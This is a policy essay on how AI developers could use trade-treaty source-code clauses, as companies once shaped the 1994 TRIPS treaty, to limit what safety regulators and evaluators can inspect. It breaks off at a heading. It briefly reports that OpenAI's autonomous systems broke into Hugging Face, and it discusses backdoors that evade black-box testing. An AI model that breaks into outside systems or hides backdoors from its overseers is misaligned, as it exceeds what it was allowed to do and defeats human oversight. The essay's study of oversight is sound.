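# How technology firms could write international rules that limit AI safety oversight

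## What AI safety overseers need to see, and how a treaty can limit it

A growing number of trade agreements forbid governments from demanding a foreign company's software source code (the human-readable instructions from which a program is built) as a condition of letting it do business. *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* (Jones, Collins and colleagues, 2024) traces the rule to technology firms' complaint that some governments were using access to their markets to obtain foreign technology. The rule now matters for AI safety because regulators, auditors and independent evaluators may have to look at things a developer keeps secret to find out whether its AI model is dangerous. Some developers and their trade associations want stronger protection for those secrets. Could AI developers use international rules to keep safety overseers from seeing what they need?

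In a hypothetical case, a country passes a law requiring a safety inspectorate to examine every powerful AI model before it goes on sale. An inspector asks a foreign developer for the code that trains and runs its model. The developer's home government writes to the inspector's trade ministry, objecting that a trade agreement between the two countries forbids the demand. The inspector must then wait for trade lawyers before asking the developer anything further.

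This inspector would have kept the code confidential. Disclosure to a public authority that has a duty of secrecy is called regulator access. Publication is a much larger demand, because it shows the information to everyone, including rivals and criminals. A non-disclosure rule is an international rule that stops a government from demanding company information or from releasing it, so it can block either one. Arguments against publication are often weak grounds for blocking regulator access.

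### Levels of access

Anyone can read the safety reports that developers publish with new models. Readers learn which tests the company ran and what it concluded, and they can hold the company to its stated promises. They don't necessarily learn whether the company tested well. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point to developers who report results only with safeguards switched on, which makes a model look safer than it will be once someone bypasses the safeguards.

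Documents filed with a regulator can reveal more than published ones, because the company does not have to worry about rivals reading them. Officials can ask about test methods, thresholds and what the training data contains, and the law can punish a false answer. But they are still reading the company's own account, which can be as brief as a yes or no. For example, OpenAI once attested to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

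Overseers can test a model themselves through an interface, by sending it prompts and studying its answers. Evaluators call this black-box access. It can reveal dangerous capabilities before release, especially if the developer supplies a version that does not refuse requests and shows the model's written reasoning. But testers can try only a small fraction of the possible prompts, the results depend on their skill, and the method is unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. Testing also takes time. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week, as Charnock and colleagues note.

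Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model responds. They are not source code in the ordinary sense, and this distinction may matter a good deal in treaty law. An overseer who can work with the weights can observe the model's internal activity, or retrain the model slightly to see which suppressed abilities surface. This white-box access allows the most accurate evaluations but also carries the greatest risk of theft. However, the overseer can do this work without taking the weights away, either on the developer's premises or through an interface to the developer's servers.

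Training records can show an overseer how a model was made, including how much hazardous material got past the filters. Source code shows how the safeguards and monitoring software around the model work, and whether they match the company's description. But code alone is a weak guide to how a large language model behaves, because its behaviour depends mostly on the weights.

Internal safety records (full test reports, incident logs, monitoring alerts, messages among staff) are the deepest level of access, and the only one that lets an overseer check how the company itself behaves. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research discusses the attack in which OpenAI's autonomous systems broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It points out that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose long before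 any finished model existed. Many risks also depend on whether a company's monitoring covers every use of a model and on how staff respond to alerts. Apollo does external testing for a living and would benefit from more of it, but its point about timing holds regardless.

Deep access at one level does not make up for missing access at another. Charnock and colleagues argue that an evaluator with the complete training data but no white-box access will still struggle to find a backdoor. Some experimental evidence on poor access comes from much simpler systems. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of two prediction models, one for reoffending and one for healthcare coverage. The auditor had to estimate whether outcomes differed between demographic groups, which is one of the easiest jobs in the field. Thinning out or anonymising the individual records, as organisations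 do to protect privacy, could raise the error rate enough to make the audit unreliable. This result applies to large language models only as a warning, but a serious one, because an overseer with bad data may reach a wrong answer and never find out. Jones and colleagues add that a weak audit can do actual harm by leading people to trust a system without good reason.

Developers have real reasons to limit access. A tester who sees the probabilities a model assigns to each word can work out details of its design. Evaluators who move between rival companies may unintentionally take know-how with them, and a leaked account of how to defeat a safety filter would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with tools that other industries already use, such as supervised reading rooms, accounts that expire and logs of every file opened. Jones and colleagues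 also mention a less respectable motive, the fear of a bad result. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which reason explains a given refusal.

### Two powers in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, gives public authorities two ways to look beyond a company's documents. One is Article 92, which covers general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Gemini. It lets the European Commission, through its AI Office, evaluate a model when the documents it has requested are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or when it is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may then request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. It must give its reasons and set a deadline, and it can fine a provider that refuses. The power took effect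 on 2 August 2026, when most of the Act's rules began to apply and enforcement started, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act*.

Article 74(13) covers high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants. A national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale, can obtain the source code of such a system by making a reasoned request. It must need the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's high-risk requirements, and it must have exhausted testing and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. The high-risk requirements do not apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so until then the authority has little to check the code against. EU legislators set these later dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), blaming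 late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states.

Both articles provide for access by regulators, not for publication. The amended text compiled by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) binds national authorities and the scientific panel's experts to confidentiality. Both articles also have regulators request code in a particular case, for stated reasons, whereas the hypothetical inspector wanted it from every developer before every sale. The difference matters because many treaties exempt specific investigations from their ban on demanding code.

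### Access by contract

A treaty that restrains governments still leaves companies free to agree to give outsiders access, and in late 2026 two leading developers did. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR staff employee-like access. The company explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it would show evaluators what it could not show the public and let them report their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, and it decides what falls within them.

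Overseers may see important evidence that they cannot publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a wider right than the one announced in October. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose this and describe in general terms what was missing. For the earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by contrast, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and METR found that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies had redacted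 nothing important to its conclusions. Two reports are too few to establish a trend, but a company has most to lose commercially when the subject is how it builds its models, and some of the largest safety questions now concern that same subject.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four embedded assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which it introduced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the task, they may see training data, source code and unfinished versions of models, according to wording quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo has six people inside the company for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally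 attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Critics interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that assessors can speak freely only with pre-approved staff and cannot read the company's internal messages, which falls well short of the "employee-like access" that chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

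These contracts weaken the argument that outside access to source code and unreleased models is too dangerous in itself, since OpenAI already allows it. A developer could fairly answer that a few vetted specialists on company laptops are a smaller risk than dozens of governments, some of whose intelligence services would like to have the weights. But the developer also chooses the specialists, what they examine and how long they stay, and it can decline to renew their contracts. An overseer the company does not want gets no contract and needs a law to gain access, and a treaty can limit such laws.

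### How a treaty reaches a regulator

A trade agreement binds states, so under the usual procedure between governments, an AI company cannot bring a complaint itself, but it can persuade its home government to bring one. That government first asks for consultations. If they fail, it can request a panel, often of three trade specialists, which decides whether the disputed measure breaks the agreement. The panel cannot strike down a law or order an inspector to return documents. But if the losing state keeps the measure, the winner may withdraw trade benefits of similar value, usually by raising tariffs. The tariffs can apply to goods unrelated to software, so dairy farmers, for example, may bear the cost of an AI inspectorate's demand.

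A country can also face tariffs without any panel ruling. Since 2025 the United States has concluded Agreements on Reciprocal Trade, bilateral deals in which partners make commitments in return for tariff terms. A partner that strays from a commitment risks losing those terms. Such pressure can work quickly, as it did against a different kind of measure, Canada's digital services tax. President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on 27 June 2025, although no panel had ruled on it. Two days later, just before the first payments were due, Canada announced that it would rescind the tax.

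Officials may also drop a measure before anyone complains. Trade ministries commonly vet draft laws, and a ministry lawyer who cannot rule out a treaty breach has good reason to advise against the draft, because the regulator would gain the inspection power while other departments and industries would bear the cost of a dispute. Scholars call this regulatory chill. New Zealand's government said in 2013 that it might hold back plain packaging for tobacco until the legal challenges to Australia's version were over, and parliament passed the law only in 2016. Australia went on to win at the World Trade Organization (WTO), so even a weak complaint against another country can delay a measure for years. It is also easy to overestimate this effect, because a minister who never wanted a measure can blame a treaty for dropping it.

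A treaty is also harder to undo than a statute. A parliament can repeal its own law by a majority vote, but removing one article from a trade agreement generally requires the partners' consent, and a government that can't get it may have to leave the whole agreement. This difficulty in dropping a rule is called lock-in. It has a legitimate purpose, since a company deciding whether to enter a market wants promises that outlast the next election. But the timing is bad for AI, because Jones and colleagues found that nobody could yet determine what an effective audit of a large model involves or how much disclosure it requires. They urged the British government to look for chances to renegotiate narrowly drafted source code provisions it had already accepted.

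No experiment can settle whether developers could use such rules against safety oversight, because nobody can assign treaties to countries at random. When officials quietly abandon an inspection power, there is also no complaint or ruling to count, so the answer has to rest on several imperfect kinds of evidence. The history of the WTO's 1994 agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) shows that companies helped shape a global treaty, but their concerns were patents and copyright. Official records identify the advisers to US trade negotiators, but not whose advice prevailed. Treaty texts and legal analysis can show what a rule forbids on paper, which may differ from what governments enforce. Lobbying documents record requests, many of which fail. Statistical studies can link lobbying to treaty language across hundreds of agreements without establishing the cause. Comparisons of campaigns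 against such rules, or of efforts to open up the negotiations, involve only a handful of cases. Because these sources have different weaknesses, a conclusion that several of them support deserves more trust than one that rests on a single source.

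## Case history: how companies shaped the 1994 treaty on intellectual property

TRIPS, the intellectual property treaty that more than a hundred ministers signed in Marrakesh on 15 April 1994, is the best historical evidence that companies can shape global law. It sets minimum standards for patents, copyright, trade marks and trade secrets, and a WTO member that falls below them can face trade sanctions. A small group of American companies helped put intellectual property on the negotiators' agenda. Then, with business federations from Europe and Japan, they wrote a draft that rich countries' proposals largely followed. But governments made substantial changes before they signed, and people who were there still disagree about how much the companies decided.

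### From WIPO to the trade talks

In the early 1980s the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, administered the main treaties on patents and copyright. These treaties left each country largely free to decide what could be patented. India, for example, granted patents on ways of making a medicine but not on the medicine itself, so Indian firms could legally copy a Western drug if they found another way to make it. Drahos (2002) quotes a doctor who found Indian drugs in Nepal to be as effective as British ones, at a tenth to a twentieth of the price.

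Edmund Pratt, who ran the American drug company Pfizer, complained of losing market share in countries with such laws. Those countries never provided much more than 10 to 12 per cent of Pfizer's sales. According to Drahos, the larger worry was that customers in rich countries might start asking why their own medicines cost so much.

The United States went to a WIPO conference in 1980 hoping to strengthen the Paris Convention, the main patent treaty. It ended up defending the existing standards, because developing countries had a majority and wanted to lower them. Further meetings failed in 1981, 1982 and 1985. Even a stronger treaty might have achieved little, since WIPO had no effective way to enforce one. The copyright treaty let states sue each other at the International Court of Justice, but no state had done so in 37 years. Pfizer's general counsel called the experience with WIPO "the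 last straw in our attempt to operate by persuasion".

Pfizer responded by taking the subject to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the WTO. Scholars use the term forum shifting for moving a negotiation to the international body where one's side has more leverage. At WIPO the United States had one vote among many, while in trade talks it could offer or withhold access to its large market. *The TRIPS Negotiations*, a page on legalanthology.ch that introduces two Swiss negotiators' memoirs, also attributes the move to repeated failures at WIPO. The U.S. government already had its own interest in the matter. Its negotiators had tried and failed to get a code against counterfeit goods in the trade round that ended in 1979.

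### Pratt, Opel and the Intellectual Property Committee

Pratt had direct access to those negotiators. In 1979 he joined the Advisory Committee on Trade Negotiations, the senior committee through which business advised the US government on trade, and he chaired it for six years from 1981. The committee set up a task force on intellectual property under John Opel, the chairman of IBM. Its consultant was Jacques Gorlin, an economist who had written a paper for IBM on using trade rules to protect software.

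The task force recommended a binding international code with a procedure for settling disputes. Until the code existed, it said, the United States should seek bilateral deals and threaten trade sanctions against countries that refused. It also suggested that the United States consider a country's patent and copyright laws when voting on its loans at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund.

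By 1986 Clayton Yeutter, the US Trade Representative, was persuaded. But he needed the European Community, Japan and Canada to agree before he could launch a new round of talks, and their own industries were not asking them for intellectual property rules. According to one of Drahos's interviewees, Yeutter asked the businessmen whether they could put pressure on those governments.

Pratt and Opel founded the Intellectual Property Committee in March 1986 to do it. Drahos lists thirteen member companies. Four made medicines (Pfizer, Merck, Johnson & Johnson and Bristol-Myers), three made chemicals (Monsanto, DuPont and FMC) and two made computers (IBM and Hewlett-Packard). The others were General Motors, General Electric, Rockwell International and the entertainment company Warner Communications. *Private Power, Public Law* (Sell, 2003) refers to twelve members, and its list for 1986 includes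 the broadcaster CBS but not FMC, Rockwell or Warner. By 1994 CBS, DuPont and General Motors had left, and Digital Equipment Corporation, Procter & Gamble and Time Warner had joined.

The committee had about six months before ministers met at Punta del Este in Uruguay to settle the agenda. American chief executives telephoned their counterparts abroad, and delegations went to Europe in June and Japan in August. Pratt then led the private-sector advisers who accompanied the US delegation to Uruguay. The ministers' declaration of September 1986 was vague, promising only to clarify existing provisions and "elaborate as appropriate new rules and disciplines". But it put intellectual property on the agenda, and developing countries never managed to remove it.

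### The 1988 draft

Yeutter next suggested that the committee join forces with UNICE, the main European business federation, and Keidanren, its Japanese counterpart. The three groups had much to disagree about. Texas Instruments was suing Japanese companies over patents, and patent law differed from one country to the next. The groups therefore didn't try to harmonise the laws in detail and looked for principles they could all accept.

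European officials still wanted to deal mainly with counterfeiting. UNICE criticized that approach as too narrow in a May 1987 paper, and over the following months the European Community's negotiators broadened their position to match. On 14 June 1988 the three groups released their joint draft, the *Basic Framework of GATT Provisions on Intellectual Property*, which was almost a hundred pages long.

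Much of the draft went well beyond existing practice. It called for patents on products and processes of every kind, but a WIPO survey the same year found that 49 of the Paris Convention's 98 members excluded medicines from patenting. The draft also called for copyright in computer programs, which only about 20 countries recognised, around half of them because of American trade pressure.

The clearest sign of the business draft's influence is the difference between two American proposals to the GATT, one sent before the draft and one after it. The first, from October 1987, contained little detail. The revised version, sent a year later, followed the structure of the business draft, took details of enforcement from it and in places used the same words. Jayashree Watal, who represented India in the drafting stage of 1990, wrote in The WIPO Journal (2011) that the texts rich countries put forward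 in 1990 were also largely based on the business draft. Watal worked at the WTO by the time she wrote this and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the companies' role.

### Section 301

Brazil and India expected to pay more for medicines under stronger patents, so a good draft would not have persuaded them. The United States could also use Section 301 of its Trade Act, which lets the government raise tariffs on a country whose practices it considers unfair. Congress extended the section to intellectual property in 1984. The United States opened a case against South Korea in November 1985 and by July 1986 had an agreement that became a model for later negotiations, including those over TRIPS.

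Brazil held out for longer. In October 1988 President Reagan imposed tariff penalties of $39 million on Brazilian paper products, some drugs and consumer electronics because Brazil refused to grant patents on medicines. Nearly a quarter of Brazil's trade was with the United States. Brazil complained to the GATT, but the rules then let the United States block a dispute panel while the tariffs stayed in place. In June 1990 Brazil's president promised to seek the law that the United States wanted, and the United States lifted the tariffs within weeks. That year, Drahos reports, a Brazilian negotiator told an Indian colleague that he was only there to observe.

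From 1989, a new procedure called Special 301 required US officials to publish lists of offenders. The first lists included five of the ten developing countries that had most firmly resisted a broad agreement at the GATT. American law also let countries escape investigation by making progress in multilateral talks, so a country that opposed TRIPS in Geneva increased its risk of facing US tariffs.

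Some governments concluded that common rules would be safer than dealing with Washington on their own. Malaysia's negotiator remembers this as her country's reason for taking part, according to *How 'Dialogue Of The Deaf' Produced A Sound Tool For Policy-Making* (Ungphakorn, 2015), a review of negotiators' memoirs. A.V. Ganesan, India's chief negotiator, recalled the constant threat of retaliation against Indian garments. In April 1989 ministers agreed that the talks would cover substantive standards for intellectual property as well as counterfeiting.

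### What business got, and what governments changed

Negotiators had five rival drafts by May 1990. Lars Anell, the Swedish diplomat who chaired the talks, combined them into one text. In December 1991, Arthur Dunkel, the head of the GATT, included a nearly final version in his draft of the whole trade package. The finished treaty partly matches the 1988 business draft.

| Subject | Business draft, 1988 | Treaty, 1994 |
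|---|---|---|
| Patents | For products and processes of every kind | At least 20 years for almost all inventions, including medicines, but states may exclude plants and animals |
| Software | Copyright in computer programs | The same |
| Public-interest exceptions | Severe limits | Governments may license a patent to others on any ground if they meet certain conditions, with tighter limits for computer chips |
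| Performers | No provision | Some protection against unauthorised recording |
| Enforcement | Court procedures, border controls and dispute settlement between states | All three, but no duty to give intellectual property more resources than other laws |
| Who must join | Only willing states at first | Every WTO member |

Business got broader membership than it had asked for. The companies had planned an optional code that developing countries might join later, but Anell encouraged negotiators to aim for an agreement that would bind everyone. TRIPS became part of the package that created the WTO, so a country could not join the WTO without accepting it.

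The companies did not get everything they wanted. American drug makers thought one or two years was enough for developing countries to change their laws. The treaty gave those countries until 2000, or until 2005 for medicines if they had not previously granted patents on them, and gave the poorest countries until 2006. Hollywood failed to get a share of the levies that France and Germany collected on blank tapes, and the head of its trade association called Dunkel's text "fatally flawed". Such complaints were partly a bargaining tactic, but the industries did keep lobbying for changes they never got.

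Governments also added their own protections. Developing countries' proposals survive, in modified form, in articles on the treaty's objectives, public-interest measures and the control of anti-competitive licences. An alliance of Commonwealth members kept parallel imports (goods bought legally in one country and resold in another) out of the WTO's dispute procedure. The hardest bargaining was over compulsory licences, which let a government authorise someone else to make a patented product. The United States wanted to allow them only in emergencies or after a proven breach of competition law. In November 1990 India proposed rules on how governments should grant these licences, without restricting their reasons. According to Watal, the European Community, Japan and Canada backed the proposal, which became Article 31.

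Even so, the semiconductor industry got a late exception. In December 1993, days before the American negotiators' mandate expired, the chip maker Intel threatened to oppose the whole trade agreement unless the licensing rule changed. Negotiators tightened the rule for semiconductors but not for medicines.

### Article 39: the treaty's own secrecy rule

Trade secrets were a new subject for a global treaty. The developing countries' draft of 1990 left them out because its sponsors did not accept that secrets were intellectual property. The sponsors lost that argument, and Article 39(2) of the final treaty requires members to let companies stop others from acquiring, using or disclosing their secrets "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". The information must have commercial value because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

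Article 39(3) covers data that companies must give to regulators. When a government requires unpublished test data before approving a medicine or farm chemical that contains a new chemical entity, it must protect the data against "unfair commercial use" if they took considerable effort to produce. It must also keep the data from disclosure, unless disclosure is necessary to protect the public or the government has taken steps to prevent unfair commercial use.

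Nobody has settled what "unfair commercial use" means. Mo (2009), in *The TRIPS Agreement*, a Stanford teaching case, describes the rule as data exclusivity, under which a generic drug maker cannot rely on the original company's trials for some period. Developing countries had rejected that reading in 2001, when they told the WTO that the article created no exclusive right and that a regulator could use data already in its files to assess a second company's version of the same drug. The United States and the European Community answered that the most effective protection was for regulators not to rely on the data for a reasonable time. Watal attributes the vagueness to rich countries' failure to agree on anything more specific, and the WTO's declaration on public health later in 2001 left the question open.

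Article 39(3) matters for AI oversight because it applies after a regulator has gained access. The drug company hands over its unpublished trial data, and the rule governs what the authority may do with it. Under a similar rule for AI, the inspector in the earlier example would get the code and could argue later about publishing any of it. A source code clause, by contrast, stops the inspector from asking for the code. The exception for protecting the public is also a useful precedent, because it means that safety can justify publishing what a company wants to keep secret.

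TRIPS itself is unlikely to give AI developers much protection against inspectors. Article 39(3) covers only medicines and farm chemicals. Model weights may well qualify as secrets under Article 39(2), but that article's test of honest commercial practice suits a dispute between rivals better than a demand from a safety authority acting under a public law.

### Who really wrote it?

In *Who Owns the Knowledge Economy?*, a briefing drawn from their book, Drahos and Braithwaite (2004) attribute the treaty to a failure of democracy. In their account, a small group of men captured American trade policy, drafted the principles with European and Japanese multinationals, and relied on US trade power to crush resistance. Sell agrees that the companies got most of what they wanted, but remarks that the same executives would have made little difference if they had been based in Burma. She argues that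 their success depended on an economy that increasingly valued intellectual property and on an American state that was ready to adopt their aims.

Sell's most useful evidence is that Pfizer also helped lead a push for strong rules on foreign investment in the same talks, with the same government's support, and the result disappointed the companies. Money and access therefore can't fully explain TRIPS. Sell points to the small, dedicated lobbying group, its command of a technical subject, and its skill in presenting patents, which American courts had long called monopolies, as part of free trade.

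The negotiators remember more give and take. *The Making of the TRIPS Agreement* (Watal and Taubman, 2015) collects accounts by people from both rich and developing countries. In his foreword, Roberto Azevêdo, then head of the WTO, emphasises that rich countries often disagreed with one another, including over trade secrets and test data. Ungphakorn, a former WTO information officer, thinks the memoirs should dispel the idea that negotiators were completely at the mercy of industry lobbies. He adds that the European Commission was shielded from lobbying at the time. That is hard to reconcile with Drahos's finding that UNICE commented on the Commission's drafts, unless "shielded" means only that lobbyists had less access than in Washington.

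Each kind of evidence has its own bias. Lobbyists who talk to researchers may exaggerate their influence, and many of Drahos's interviewees are anonymous, so nobody else can question them. Negotiators may be tempted to play down the lobbyists' influence, and these negotiators wrote their accounts two decades later for a book published by the WTO. Important people are also missing from the book. Michael Kirk, the American negotiator who telephoned the chip industry to say that it had its exception, could not take part.

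The witnesses also contradict each other. An Indian negotiator told Drahos that India hardly cared about the Section 301 case against it in 1991, which is hard to reconcile with Ganesan's comparison to a sword of Damocles. Gorlin, the companies' economist, attributed the manoeuvre on compulsory licences to the European Community, while Watal attributes it to India.

Archives are better on such points, because a dated proposal shows who suggested a wording and when. They can't show why other governments accepted it, or what the United States would have demanded without Pfizer and IBM. Judging by the available evidence, the companies had the most influence over the agenda and early drafts. They had less once governments began trading concessions, especially on issues where the United States and Europe disagreed. An American negotiator told Drahos that the treaty was weakest for his side on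 those issues.

### Could AI developers repeat it?

AI developers today have some of the advantages that Pratt and Opel had. The clearest is a powerful home government willing to use tariffs. The one they are least likely to share is a lack of organised opponents.

The Intellectual Property Committee held together companies that made drugs, chemicals, cars, computers and films by limiting itself to their shared interests. AI developers compete more directly with one another, and they differ on how much outsiders should see. Anthropic and OpenAI now let chosen evaluators examine some internal material, while a company that publishes its model weights has one less secret to protect. These differences may not matter much, since the companies in 1988 produced a joint draft even though they could not agree on patent procedure. AI developers could likewise oppose compulsory disclosure of source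 code while disagreeing about nearly everything else in AI policy.

Technology firms would also need a government to put forward their proposal. The United States is the obvious candidate, and since 2025 it has been writing commitments into its Agreements on Reciprocal Trade. But in the 1980s it could not get intellectual property onto the GATT's agenda without Europe, and on this subject Europe would be an awkward partner, because the AI Act lets EU authorities request source code. A worldwide treaty like TRIPS therefore looks harder to get than a series of bilateral deals.

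Bilateral deals may be enough to spread the rules that technology firms want. Each agreement that Washington reached in the 1980s brought the other country closer to American standards on intellectual property, until accepting TRIPS was "no big deal", as one former American negotiator told Drahos. Tariff threats, like the one that made Canada back down on its digital services tax, work best on countries that sell a large share of their exports to the United States, as Brazil did. India held out longer because it had a big domestic market.

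Intellectual property was new to most trade negotiators in 1986, and the American team brought business experts who sometimes sat in the room and passed notes. The gap in expertise could be worse in AI, because many of the relevant facts exist only inside the companies. There is also no settled standard for an AI audit, so a trade official has little basis for disputing a company's claim that inspectors don't need to see the code. The EU's AI Office and independent evaluators such as METR now have some expertise, but it will help only if trade ministries consult them before agreeing to a text.

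Opposition to TRIPS was weak mainly because it came late. Developing countries were divided, and African governments never got into the small meetings where much of the treaty was drafted. Watal recalls that the public in rich countries was, if anything, hostile to the developing countries' cause. India's generic drug makers did little until after the signing, and the international campaign over access to medicines came later still. AI developers would face people who remember that campaign, and researchers have already warned governments about source code clauses. But a trade negotiation can end before most safety specialists learn that it affects their field.

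## Official records: who advises US trade negotiators

A few hundred people outside government can follow a US trade negotiation while it is under way. They sit on trade advisory committees, which US law requires negotiators to consult, and most come from business. Pfizer's Edmund Pratt chaired the senior committee in the 1980s. Congress created the system in Section 135 of the Trade Act of 1974. The committees' rules, charters and reports are good evidence of who can see a trade text early.

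### How Section 135 works

Section 135, in Title 19 (Customs Duties) of the U.S. Code, requires the President to seek outside advice on negotiating objectives before entering a trade agreement, and on how the agreement works afterwards. Committees at three levels provide this advice.

The Advisory Committee for Trade Policy and Negotiations is the top tier of the trade advisory system. The President appoints its members, up to 45 of them, on the recommendation of the US Trade Representative. They must include representatives of labour, environmental groups, consumers, industry, farming and retail. The next tier consists of general policy committees on subjects such as labour and agriculture. The Trade Representative appoints their members after consulting the relevant cabinet secretaries. Committees for particular industries or subjects do the most technical work. They include the Industry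 Trade Advisory Committees, whose members the Trade Representative and the Secretary of Commerce choose together.

Industry advisers can learn a great deal about a negotiation. The U.S. Department of Commerce and Office of the U.S. Trade Representative's *ITAC Operations Manual* (2018) lists American strategies and tactics, "bargaining positions and fall-back offers", and estimates of what each side might trade away. Advisers had to read classified papers on government premises, but officials could send them other sensitive documents. Advisers could also consult colleagues in their own firms if they kept to general terms, for example by asking a hypothetical question, though it seems hard to check whether they did.

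In 2018, every member needed a Secret-level security clearance. Applicants for the current term need only pass a "moderate risk public trust" check and sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative's *Notice of Continuation and Request for Applications* (2026).

The Federal Advisory Committee Act normally requires advisory bodies to announce their meetings, let the public attend and release their documents. Section 135 lifts these duties whenever officials decide that disclosure would seriously compromise US trade policy or bargaining positions. Officials still take detailed minutes of closed meetings, but keep them in a reading room for advisers. The 2018 manual also prohibited members from disclosing their committee's advice to anyone else. Even when exempt from these duties, each committee must still be "fairly balanced" under the Act, and several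 groups have gone to court over what that means.

Advisers can travel with an American delegation and sit in on international meetings if the delegation's head agrees, though they may not speak or negotiate for the United States. The Trade Representative does not have to follow their advice but must by law inform a committee of any significant departure from it.

When a negotiation ends, each advisory committee whose field the agreement affects must report on it to the President, Congress and the Trade Representative. The report is due within 30 days after the President notifies Congress of the intention to enter the agreement. Officials play no part in writing these reports, which makes them useful evidence of what the advisers thought. However, the requirement covers only agreements made under the fast-track procedure, in which Congress votes on a deal without amending it, and that procedure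 lapsed in July 2021. The law therefore requires no reports on the Agreements on Reciprocal Trade that Washington has concluded since 2025, so outsiders have lost one of their few sources of information about the advisory system.

### Who sits on the committees

On 16 July 2026 the Commerce Department and the Trade Representative's office filed new four-year charters for the fifteen industry committees. Each committee has up to 50 members, and they meet about six times a year on average. Three deal with subjects close to AI oversight. The *Charter of the Industry Trade Advisory Committee on Digital Economy* covers information technology, electronic commerce, and digital products and services. The *Charter of the Industry Trade Advisory Committee on Intellectual Property Rights* sets up the committee that would normally discuss trade secrets. The third committee covers standards and technical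 trade barriers, so companies would naturally go there to complain that a foreign country tests AI models before allowing their sale.

Companies, unions and nonprofits can all apply, but an organisation must either trade internationally or represent members that do. If officials decide that a committee needs them, organisations representing members with a "demonstrated interest in international trade" can also qualify. A nonprofit that evaluates AI models and has no members would struggle to meet any of these criteria. Officials also consider whether an applicant can contribute to the "America First Trade Policy" and the need for a balance of viewpoints, regions and sizes of organisation.

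Advisers are unpaid and cover their own travel, which a trade association with a Washington office can afford more easily than a small charity can. The government spends little on the system. The International Trade Administration's *ITAC 11 Charter* estimates the steel committee's annual cost at $54,205, including about a third of one official's time.

No roster for the new term appears to be public. The Office of the U.S. Trade Representative's *Industry Trade Advisory Committees* page refers readers to the Commerce Department's site, where the International Trade Administration's *Industry Trade Advisory Center* page gives a total of over 300 industry executives but no names. The Trade Representative's *Advisory Committee for Trade Policy and Negotiations (ACTPN)* page doesn't name the members of the top committee either. Yet officials have filled at least some seats. MarineLink (2026)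 carried a company's announcement that its chief executive had joined the small business committee on 16 July. In 2018 the two agencies described membership lists as "routinely" public.

Without a roster, outsiders cannot tell how many current advisers work for AI developers or their trade associations, or whether any represent labour, consumers or AI safety. The most recent usable evidence is the membership lists at the end of two reports that advisers wrote on what became the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement.

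*Trade Agreement with Mexico and potentially Canada* (2018), a report by the Industry Trade Advisory Committee on the Digital Economy, lists eleven committee members, out of a maximum of 50. Seven came from companies, including AT&T, Cisco and Intel, and four from industry associations, such as the Telecommunications Industry Association. None represented labour, consumers or any safety body. The companies that now lead AI development had no seats of their own, though an association may have represented some of them.

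The second is the Industry Trade Advisory Committee on Intellectual Property Rights' *Addendum to the Report of the Industry Trade Advisory Committee* (2018). It lists seventeen members, all from companies, trade or professional associations, or law firms representing them. Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson, which had helped found the Intellectual Property Committee in 1986, had seats. The report records a dissent by the members representing makers of generic and biosimilar drugs, who rejected the majority's favourable opinion of the agreement. A committee can balance rival businesses and still have no member whose job is to consider patients or the people an unsafe AI model might harm.

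The business share was also high across the whole system. *The Washington Post* counted 566 advisers in 2014, of whom 480 (85 per cent) came from companies or industry groups. The Office of Sen. Warren, a critic of the arrangement, later complained in a letter to three government departments that membership had leaned heavily towards multinational companies and their associations for decades. The industry committees had over 375 executives in 2008, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Industry Trade Advisory Committees*. They now have over 300, but these totals don't show whether the mix of members has changed.

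The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the whole trade advisory committee system in 2002. It found the structure largely unchanged since 1980, even though trade policy had shifted from tariffs towards subjects like intellectual property and food safety. Most members it surveyed were satisfied with much of how the committees worked, but over a quarter thought the system had not realised its potential. Environmental and labour representatives reported feeling marginalised because they had seats on few committees. In 2007, the GAO found that late charter renewals and slow appointments had left some committees unable to meet.

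### Lawsuits over "fairly balanced"

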